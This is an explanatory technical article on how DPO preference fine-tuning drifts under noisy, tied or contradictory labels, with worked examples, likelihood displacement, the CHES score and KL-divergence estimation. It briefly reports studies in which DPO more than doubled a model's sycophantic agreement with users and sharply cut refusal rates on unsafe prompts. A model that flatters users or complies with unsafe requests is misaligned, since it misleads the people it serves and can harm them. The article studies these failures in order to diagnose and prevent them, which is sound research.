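# Preventing arbitrary drift in language models fine-tuned on noisy or tied preferences

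## How preference comparisons change a language model

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. It follows two other stages in the order set out in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on comparisons. A last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check often follows.

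A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. For example, the prompt might be "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?", with response A "About a week, peeled or not" and response B "A month or so." An annotator, either a person or another model, marks A as better, which makes A the winner and B the loser. Training on this pair should make the model more likely to produce A and less likely to produce B.

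Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a response as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, lowering the probability of response B raises the total probability of the other responses, but the probability of response A does not necessarily rise.

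Developers track how far the policy has moved by comparing it with the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model usually saved before preference training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, developers sample responses from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's for each response, and average the results. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

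### Rewards, and a price for leaving the reference

A comparison gives an order, while training needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two. It gives each response a hidden score r, its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the model also requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. They add that real preferences break this rule when different qualities decide different comparisons.

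Given rewards, the standard objective asks for the policy that maximises

average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy, reference)

The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of distance. A large β holds the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it chase reward. If the policy can be any distribution at all, the best one, here written q, has a simple form:

q(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

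Here ref(y) is the reference model's probability of response y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective divided by β equals log Z minus the KL divergence from the policy to q. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the policy equals q.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. With β at 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. With β at 0.5, it gives them 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06, and the KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.12 to 0.39. In both cases B stays twice as likely as C, as it was in the reference, because the best policy changes the ratio between two responses only when their rewards differ.

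### The DPO loss and its gradient

The older way to use this objective is to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy against it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log[q(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

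P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β log[q(A)/ref(A)] − β log[q(B)/ref(B)])

It remains to put the policy in training, π, in the place of q and to look for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. For a pair with winner w and loser l, that means minimising

loss = −log sigmoid(m), where m = β log[π(w)/ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/ref(l)]

The margin m is the difference between two implicit rewards, one for each response in the pair. A response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

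Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this derivation is exact only for a policy that can represent every possible distribution, which a neural network with a finite number of parameters cannot do. The KL penalty is also no longer explicit. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces it only at the optimum, so it does not actively constrain the policy before it gets there.

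A gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

β × sigmoid(−m) × [gradient of log π(w) − gradient of log π(l)]

The bracketed term pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and the factor sigmoid(−m) weights that push. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. A pair with an obvious winner therefore gets the same weight in the first step as a pair whose label was effectively random. Later, the weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the policy has moved against the label. According to *MixDPO* (2026), the fixed β has a similar effect, because using one value for all pairs amounts to assuming that all labels reflect the same confidence.

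The shrinking weight may limit the policy's movement less than it seems to. With β at 0.1, the margin reaches 2 only when the log of the odds between winner and loser has moved by 20, a factor of almost 500 million. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is only 0.1 per token, but it still leaves the policy a lot of room to move. The weight can also shrink too early. If the reference gives the loser the higher probability, the margin becomes positive as soon as the policy narrows the gap, even while the loser remains the likelier response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". Even when the reference policy came from a training method meant to reduce the mismatch, it favoured the loser in about 45 per cent of pairs.

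### Where the responses come from

In offline training, the developer collects the pairs once and trains on that fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy generates new responses during training, and a judge or a reward model labels them. Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model is also online, but the reward model gives each new response a score, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely.

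*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of fresh responses from the effect of a different loss. It used the same loss, a squared-error relative of DPO, both online and offline, and changed only the source of the responses. On four open datasets, the online runs generally did better at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four. The models were small by today's standards, but later work also found an advantage for online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that fully online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and that both clearly beat offline DPO. A version that refreshed its responses less frequently performed almost as well as those two.

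The advantage of training on fresh responses may depend partly on how well they are labelled. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, concludes from controlled experiments that iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO in large part because it adds an explicit preference model. In *CroCo* (2026), however, online DPO did worse than offline DPO when an external reward model supplied the labels, because the policy kept optimising against that model's biases as its own output changed. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem in iterative training, where wrong preference signals carry over from one round to the next and grow.

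Developers still use both reinforcement learning and DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the training signal applies to the policy's own responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe open models with a DPO stage. Instella's first DPO run converged but left the model less accurate than the checkpoint it started from. Its developers suspected not the labels but two mechanisms that spread work across the model's sub-networks, which had settings meant for higher learning rates. DPO improved the model when both were switched off, so a bad run is not by itself evidence of bad comparisons.

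### Four kinds of unreliable comparison

A label flip occurs when an annotator marks the worse response as the winner, such as "A month or so" for the question about eggs. A dataset's flip rate is the share of its labels that are flipped. The gradient for a flipped pair has the same form as before, but with winner and loser exchanged, so the step directly opposes the real preference. The step may also be strong, because if training on other pairs has already led the policy to favor the correct answer, a week, the flipped pair has a negative margin and a weight above one half.

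When two responses are equally good, neither can correctly be labelled the winner. "About a week" and "Roughly seven days" are one such pair, and Bradley-Terry gives each an even chance of winning. Some preference models allow a tie as an outcome, but a dataset with only two labels has to record a winner. The policy then learns from whatever else distinguishes the responses, such as length or phrasing. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) observes that training can reduce a contrastive loss like DPO's through any difference between winner and loser. Annotators also disagree more on close calls. In the human study in *Direct Preference Optimization*, they agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time when the two systems being compared were close in quality and 87 per cent when one was clearly worse, where random choices would give 50 per cent. *Olmo 3* avoids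 most such pairs by comparing responses from a strong model with responses from a much weaker one.

Contradictory labels arise when the same two responses, or two very similar pairs, get opposite verdicts. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, since one reader may want a short answer and another may want storage advice. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to remove uncertainty about the labels, although it does reduce uncertainty about which prompts and responses occur. The DPO loss favors a sensible margin when annotators disagree. If seven in ten choose A, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 0.85, where the sigmoid equals 0.7, and if five in ten do, it is lowest at zero. However, the loss does not specify how much probability the two responses should have together.

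Coverage is how well the comparison data represent the responses that a policy might produce. It can be poor even where the labels are perfect, and it is always thin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes preference datasets as covering "a minuscule portion" of possible prompts and responses. If a dataset has only one comparison about storing duck eggs, that comparison, including its accidents of wording, determines what the model learns for every similar prompt, because there are no neighbouring pairs to correct it. Poor coverage is a greater risk for offline training than for online training. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that offline contrastive methods need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best policy.

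### Large shifts and arbitrary shifts

A shift is arbitrary when the preferences do not determine it, whatever its size. When β fell from 1 to 0.5 in the example of A, B and C, the policy moved much further from the reference, but this shift was not arbitrary because the rewards and β determined every new probability.

Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons, both between the first and second responses, and each wins once. Nobody compared the third with anything. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between the first two responses and gives the third none. It is also at its minimum when the third has all the probability, and for infinitely many policies in between. Training can therefore end with a policy that produces only the third response.

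Preferences can leave this kind of freedom even when they don't contradict each other. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) shows that the DPO loss doesn't change if the log-probabilities of the winner and loser shift by the same constant, a property it calls likelihood underdetermination. The winner can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the loser falls faster, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which responses gain depends partly on how the network's internal representations of them align with those of the winner and loser. This alignment is a property of the network, not of anyone's preferences. Guo and colleagues remove the underdetermination with a regulariser that covers all responses, not only the labelled ones. Any optimal policy then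 multiplies the reference probability of every tied or uncompared response by the same constant, so the ratios between them don't change, as with B and C above.

How often each pair of responses is compared can also determine which way the policy moves, even with clean and unlimited data. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Most of the comparisons are between the first and the third. The first rightly wins most of those, so the parameter goes up, and the second response, the best of the three, becomes less likely than before training. A different mix of pairs, with the same underlying preferences, would have moved the policy the other way.

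In a full-sized model, it is harder to distinguish arbitrary drift from change directed by the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agrees with its user more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model gave a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. If the strong model's responses also agreed with the user more, the data did set the direction of this shift, even though preferring better answers is different from preferring agreement.

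## Why unreliable comparisons push a model in arbitrary directions

### The best margin for a single pair

Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, and that A wins a share q of the comparisons. The average DPO loss on this pair depends only on m, the margin of A over B:

average loss = −q × log sigmoid(m) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−m)

The slope of this curve is sigmoid(m) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where sigmoid(m) equals q, which happens at

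best margin = log(q / (1 − q))

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives this optimum and uses it to work out how label noise affects DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a matching result through the gradient. If each response had its own parameters, a small step would change a response's log-probability in proportion to its observed win rate minus the win rate implied by the current policy. The implied rate starts at 0.5 for every pair, so at first an even split causes no change, and a single label causes five times as much change as a 6 to 4 split.

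A pair with only one label has no best margin. Here q is 1 and the slope is negative at every m, so each further step widens the margin, though by less and less. If steps of equal strength always moved the margin by the same amount, it would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training would add about 2.3. At a β of 0.1, that increase multiplies the odds between the two responses by ten billion. The growth stops only when training ends or updates from other pairs counteract it.

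This is only excessive for a real preference, but it is wrong from the first step for a tie because, as *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out, DPO treats the recorded label as certain.

Collecting more labels on the pair helps less than one might expect. If ten annotators each toss a fair coin to choose between two equally good responses, they split 5 to 5 only about 25 per cent of the time. If they split 6 to 4, the best margin is log 1.5, or 0.41, and the policy reaches it by multiplying the reference's odds in favour of whichever response happened to win by 1.5^(1/β). The table gives this factor for every possible split.

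| Split | Chance of this split | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 41% | 58 | 2.25 |
| 7 to 3 | 23% | 4,800 | 5.4 |
| 8 to 2 | 9% | 1 million | 16 |
| 9 to 1 | 2% | 3.5 billion | 81 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.2% | no limit | no limit |

Suppose ten annotators choose at random between two equal responses. With β set to 0.1, as many developers do, the most common outcome is a policy that favours one response by 58 to 1. The typical random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of annotators, so at the same β it would take about 2,400 annotators to keep that error from changing the odds by more than a factor of 1.5.

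These figures assume that the policy can set the odds of each pair separately and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. In a real run, pairs share the network's parameters and training usually stops earlier, so the table shows the direction in which the loss pushes the policy, not how far a given model will have moved.

### Wrong labels: bias and chance

Label flips that strike at random don't, on average, turn the policy around. Let p be the share of clean labels that would favour A, and let ε be the flip rate. The observed share is then

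q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and annotators flip 20 per cent of the labels, q is 0.74. The best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05, and at a β of 0.1 the log-odds between the responses move by about 10 instead of 22. The formula also implies that q − 0.5 equals (1 − 2ε) × (p − 0.5), so the better response keeps a positive margin as long as annotators flip fewer than half of the labels, and a tie remains a tie. Symmetric flips leave the policy closer to the reference than clean labels would, which reduces quality somewhat but doesn't cause drift.

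Flips can also favour one kind of response, and the general formula of Qu and colleagues allows for this with two separate flip rates. Suppose that A and B are equally good, but A is longer. Annotators who would choose A on reflection pick B by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Those who would choose B pick A by mistake 30 per cent of the time, because length looks like effort. The probability q that A is labelled as preferred is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. This has the same effect as the accidental 6 to 4 split, but hiring more annotators would not average it out, and it pushes the model towards longer responses in every tied pair of the dataset.

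The result for symmetric flips depends on averaging over labels, which has to happen across pairs when each pair has only one label. In a set of 100 similar pairs, for example, 74 labels might be right and 26 wrong. If the network gives all the pairs the same margin, the pushes from the right and wrong labels balance when that margin is 1.05. At that point each correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.26 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.74, so the totals are equal (74 × 0.26 = 26 × 0.74).

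A network that can tell the pairs apart can reduce the loss further by using accidents of wording to give each pair a margin that fits its own label. Like those of any pair with a single label, the margins of the 26 flipped pairs then grow without limit, but in the wrong direction. The features that separate these 26 pairs from the other 74 have nothing to do with quality, and the model may apply them to prompts that no annotator saw. *PLC-DPO* (2026) says that DPO turns the error in flipped and directionless pairs "into a direct gradient on the policy". Memorising the labels makes that gradient specific to each pair, so the other pairs don't cancel it.

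In iterative DPO, each round's policy, errors included, becomes the next round's reference. Random labelling errors drawn afresh each round would partly cancel out, but a consistent bias would compound. If the labels favoured one of two equal responses 60 per cent of the time, three rounds trained to their optimum at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of that response over the other by nearly 200,000. According to *TPMM-DPO*, stronger KL regularisation keeps the policy closer to the reference but does not fully deal with systematic noise in the labels.

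Memorisation usually takes repeated passes over the data, but Rafailov and colleagues saw quality start to fall before DPO had finished its first pass. This suggests that memorising labels does not fully explain the decline.

### What the loss leaves free

The loss itself accounts for part of the remainder, because it contains only differences between log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with linear algebra. Each comparison is a row of numbers with one entry for every possible response: +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everything else. The policy is a column that holds log(π/ref) for each response. Multiplying a row by the column, and then by β, gives the margin of that comparison. Because there are vastly more possible responses than comparisons, many changes to the column leave every margin exactly as it was. These changes form the null space of the matrix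 of comparisons.

In their three-response example, the two contradictory labels give the rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Adding one number to the first two entries of the column and a different number to the third changes neither margin. So if the reference gives all three responses the same probability, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) both have a loss of log 2 per comparison. The policy (0, 0, 1) matches this loss only in the limit, because the ratio of the first two probabilities is undefined when both are zero.

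Even with a single, correct label, the policy can move in the same direction without changing the loss, so the contradiction between the two labels doesn't create this freedom. Guo and colleagues identified it as likelihood underdetermination. The contradiction does give the loss a minimum at a finite margin, which lets us speak of several policies at the minimum. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, one can scale the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by a common factor, distribute the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, and still have a minimiser.

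A policy trained only on the balanced pair would stay at the reference, because the gradients of the two comparisons are exact opposites there and cancel. But if some other pair, or the random order of the training batches, lowers the probabilities of the first two responses together, nothing in the DPO loss raises them again. The objective from which DPO is derived would raise them, because it includes an explicit KL penalty. For example, the policy (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) has a KL divergence of 0.70 from the uniform reference, so that objective would impose a penalty of 0.70β, while the DPO loss would impose none.

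Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, make the gap more precise by constructing a second objective whose penalty covers only the responses that appear in the data. It leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the standard objective, but the two can have very different best policies. In the KL divergence, a response whose probability is t times its reference value contributes ref × t × log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, not at 1. Under the standard objective, the other responses add to the penalty when they absorb the displaced probability, but under the second objective they add nothing. As long as some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the second objective's best policy gives every compared response, winners included, at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. The theorem is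 about the second objective and doesn't predict where a DPO run will end, but a developer who minimises the DPO loss can't be sure of having optimised the standard objective rather than the second one.

DPO also provides no training signal for the opening tokens that two responses share. If a winner begins "About a week" and a loser "About a month", the tokens "About a" have the same context in both, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. If the policy starts out with too little confidence in one of these tokens, DPO does not correct it. After the first difference, the contexts diverge, so even identical tokens need not cancel. *TAB-PO* (2026) analyzes this cancellation for structured outputs such as JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, where two responses may differ in only a few tokens. The DPO loss also sets no lower limit on the probability of any single token in the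 winner.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the freedom matters in practice on a toy problem small enough to track every possible outcome. A policy makes three choices in a row, each with three options, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three sequences, then trained it on one comparison between two of them. They tried DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. A large share of the probability generally went to sequences outside the comparison data and became concentrated on a few of them. With DPO, the preferred sequence kept a lot of probability in one run, but the curves were noisy in that run and in three repeats. The researchers take this as a sign that the loss has many solutions, each with a different amount of probability on unseen sequences.

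One comparison for 27 sequences is a deliberately extreme case, although real datasets cover a far smaller fraction of the possible responses. The policy drifted even though the single label was correct, because the data did not fully determine what the policy should do.

### When the winner itself becomes less likely

Which of the open directions a model takes depends on how its parameters connect one response to another. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response y fastest. A small training step on a pair with winner w and loser l changes the log-probability of any response y, in the pair or outside it, by approximately

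step size × β × sigmoid(−m) × [g(y)·g(w) − g(y)·g(l)]

The dot product g(y)·g(w) is large and positive when the same change in parameters raises the probability of both y and w. If the label on the pair flips at the start of training, the bracket changes sign for every response. A random label on a tied pair therefore determines which of the two responses gains probability and whether thousands of unrelated responses gain or lose it.

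For the winner, the bracket becomes |g(w)|² − g(w)·g(l). *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the first term as reinforcement and the second as drag from the loser. In the paper's measurements, the two gradients typically point in similar directions, so the second term usually holds the winner back, and DPO gives both terms the same weight. Suppose the winner's gradient has a length of 1, the loser's a length of 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The winner then moves by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the loser by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both become less likely, but the margin grows by 0.85, so the loss falls. Chen and colleagues note that the margin can also grow because both responses become more likely, or because the loser becomes less likely while the winner holds steady. For a given margin, the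 loss is the same in all three cases.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the winners. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The researchers briefly trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. They repeated this ten times for each pair, with different prompts. In every case they report, the preferred token's probability fell, and its lowest point was 0.21 to 0.96 below its starting value.

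Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

The theory in the same paper explains how training a model to prefer one way of declining over another can make it more likely to agree. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by the dot product of this vector with the model's internal state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the state along the difference between their two vectors. This difference largely cancels what the two responses have in common, so the model learns from what remains. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for negation and the second for being a plain one-word answer,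 with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Adding it to the state lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 2.

This matters for ties because equally good responses are often similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports its most alarming result on such pairs, from an attempt to make two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more reliably. The researchers sampled two responses from the model for each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. But the models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the winner. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to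 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so the falls were not due to the reward model's particular choices.

### A score for finding the pairs responsible

For responses of more than one token, Razin and colleagues derived a score that estimates in advance how much displacement a pair will cause. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H(y) be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes just before predicting each token of y. Then

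CHES = H(w)·H(l) − H(w)·H(w)

The score has the same form as drag minus reinforcement, but uses sums of internal vectors instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall for the winner. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets and took groups of 512 pairs at the lowest, 25th, 50th, 75th and highest percentiles. They then ran DPO on each group separately. In their main results on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Winners lost the most probability in the highest group and gained probability in the lowest. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final internal vectors, predicted almost nothing. This is a reason not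 to look for dangerous pairs by eye or with a text-matching tool, since the similarity that matters is inside the model.

The high-scoring pairs often had a loser that was longer than the winner. In current models, the internal vectors of different responses nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer loser adds more positive terms to the score. The refusal experiment therefore used a version of the score that corrects for length. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave comparable results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding a term that rewards the winner's likelihood also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals by less.

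Discarding 85 per cent or more of a dataset is drastic, and two later works object to it. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that pairs of similar responses still hold usable information, even if DPO extracts it badly. They call such pairs noisy, meaning that the responses are close by the model's measure, not that the label is wrong. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that keeping the difficult pairs and training on them differently beat several versions of DPO that add a term to protect the winner. Neither work disputes that plain DPO on these pairs causes displacement.

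### Interference between pairs

The single-prompt experiment shows that displacement can arise within one pair. Kim and colleagues found that it can also arise from combining pairs that cause no trouble individually. When they took one gradient step on a single pair, the winner rose and the loser fell, as intended. Most other responses barely moved, except for one similar in meaning to the winner, which also rose. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the winners fell. Their explanation is that an update meant for one response also affects others with related meanings, and the combined effect of many updates can outweigh the push that a winner receives from its own pair. The analysis in *Unintentional Unalignment* also shows that additional pairs can lower a winner. This happens when the same response is the loser for another prompt, but it can also happen when the other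 pairs have quite distinct preferences.

Through interference, one unreliable label can affect unrelated responses. If the labels are random, their effects on any one response partly cancel. Early in training, 10,000 random pushes of equal size typically add up to about 100 times a single push, whereas 10,000 consistent ones add up to 10,000 times. Some random labels in a large dataset may therefore do little damage where many good pairs affect the same behaviour. The risk is greatest where there are few such pairs, as with the single comparison about duck eggs.

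Training on one token can also shift the others because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the last. If the model could adjust each token's score directly, one gradient step of size 1 against the third token's log-probability would lower its score by 0.99 and raise the other two scores by their current probabilities, 0.90 and 0.09. The odds of the first token over the second would then rise from 10 to about 22, although no comparison involved either of them. Researchers call this the squeezing effect.

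*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports squeezing in a model with 410 million parameters, trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probabilities of winners and losers both fell, while outputs in which the model was already confident became more likely. The effect was disproportionately large in regions of low probability. For models that handle images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to easy losers, which are losing responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the loser's part of the gradient can remain large and noisy, so a developer who watches only the loss would not notice the problem.

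### Whether a falling likelihood is harmful

Displacement is common, and DPO has still improved many models, so displacement can't always be harmful. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect displacement. Developers often train the reference to imitate the winners before DPO begins, so the winners resemble samples from the reference. The average of log(π/ref) over samples from the reference is minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Under these conditions, any movement away from the reference lowers the winners' average log-probability.

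They also found that response quality improved at first as the winners' likelihood fell, and declined only after the fall passed a certain point. Some displacement therefore seems to be part of ordinary progress. The argument from the KL divergence is weaker when the winners come from a different source than the reference, such as a stronger model. It also doesn't establish where the lost probability goes, which determined whether a model shifted to a lower-case "yes" or stopped refusing.

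A model can still lose accuracy even when training keeps the winner's likelihood steady. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart, using a form of DPO with an added term that anchors the winner. The winners' implicit reward stayed roughly flat, as intended, and more than 96 per cent of the growth in the margin came from suppressing the losers. Yuan then measured accuracy on three tasks about company filings, averaged over eight runs. Accuracy barely changed on extracting fields from a filing (−0.55 percentage points), but it fell 3.5 points on writing a structured call to a software tool and 30 points on sorting questions into five categories, where the answer had to be a bare label. The preference pairs contained no examples of the sorting task, and most rewarded long analytical answers, but they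 contained no examples of the extraction task either. Yuan ran no comparison without the anchoring term, so the study can't show which part of the training caused the loss.

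## Measuring how far a model has moved and when to stop

### KL from the policy's own samples

The DPO loss does not show how far a policy has moved, so developers have to measure that separately. The usual starting point is the KL divergence from policy to reference. The exact value is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model, so developers estimate it from the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts:

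estimated KL = average of [log π(y) − log ref(y)] over responses y sampled from the policy

In the earlier example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best policy at a β of 0.5 gives them 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06. The log-ratio is 0.73 for A and −1.27 for B or C. Five samples with four As and one B give an estimated KL divergence of (4 × 0.73 − 1.27) / 5 = 0.33, fairly close to the true value of 0.39. Three As and two Bs give −0.07, although a KL divergence can't be negative. About 20% of five-sample batches will give a negative estimate.

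Many training libraries avoid negative values with an estimator John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term makes every sample's total zero or greater, and it doesn't change the expected value because it averages zero over the policy's samples. In the example, each sample of A now contributes 0.21 and each sample of B or C contributes 1.29, so the batch that gave −0.07 gives 0.64.

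Schulman's added term can make the KL estimate much noisier. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared estimators on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the plain average was 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version was 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The added term becomes very large when the policy produces a response that it now gives very little probability but that is still much more likely under the reference model, here a negative review. Amini and colleagues prefer to compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and add these up. That estimate is never negative, had a standard deviation of 0.11, and uses distributions that the models compute anyway.

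All of this works only if the policy generated the responses. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, Schulman's formula still gives a non-negative number, but that number doesn't estimate KL in either direction. It is easy to make this mistake by applying the formula to the preferred responses in a preference dataset.

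An estimator that measures KL well may still fail as a training penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plain log-ratio gives the correct gradient when the developer subtracts it from the reward in reinforcement learning. If the developer puts it directly in the loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy. Schulman's estimator gives a biased gradient in either place. In the paper's experiments, training collapsed when it was in the reward but stayed stable when it was in the loss.

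Even a perfect estimate of KL does not show whether a shift is arbitrary or justified by the preferences. KL is summed over tokens, so it rises when a policy starts writing longer answers, even if each token has changed no more than before. It also does not cover prompts outside the measured set.

### KL from the reference's samples

The opposite direction swaps the roles of the two models:

estimated opposite KL = average of [log ref(y) − log π(y)] over responses y sampled from the reference

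For A, B and C the true value is 0.47, not far from 0.39, but the two directions can differ greatly. Suppose the policy stops producing C and splits its probability evenly between A and B. The KL from policy to reference is only 0.22, because the policy's samples never include C, but the opposite KL is infinite. Now suppose the policy gives 5 per cent of its probability to a new response that the reference would produce once in a million tries. The KL from policy to reference is about 0.49, and the opposite KL is only 0.05. The policy's samples are therefore better for finding new behaviour, and the reference's samples are better for finding lost behaviour. Repeating the measurement with the reference's samples also takes less compute, because the reference is frozen and one set of its responses will do for every checkpoint.

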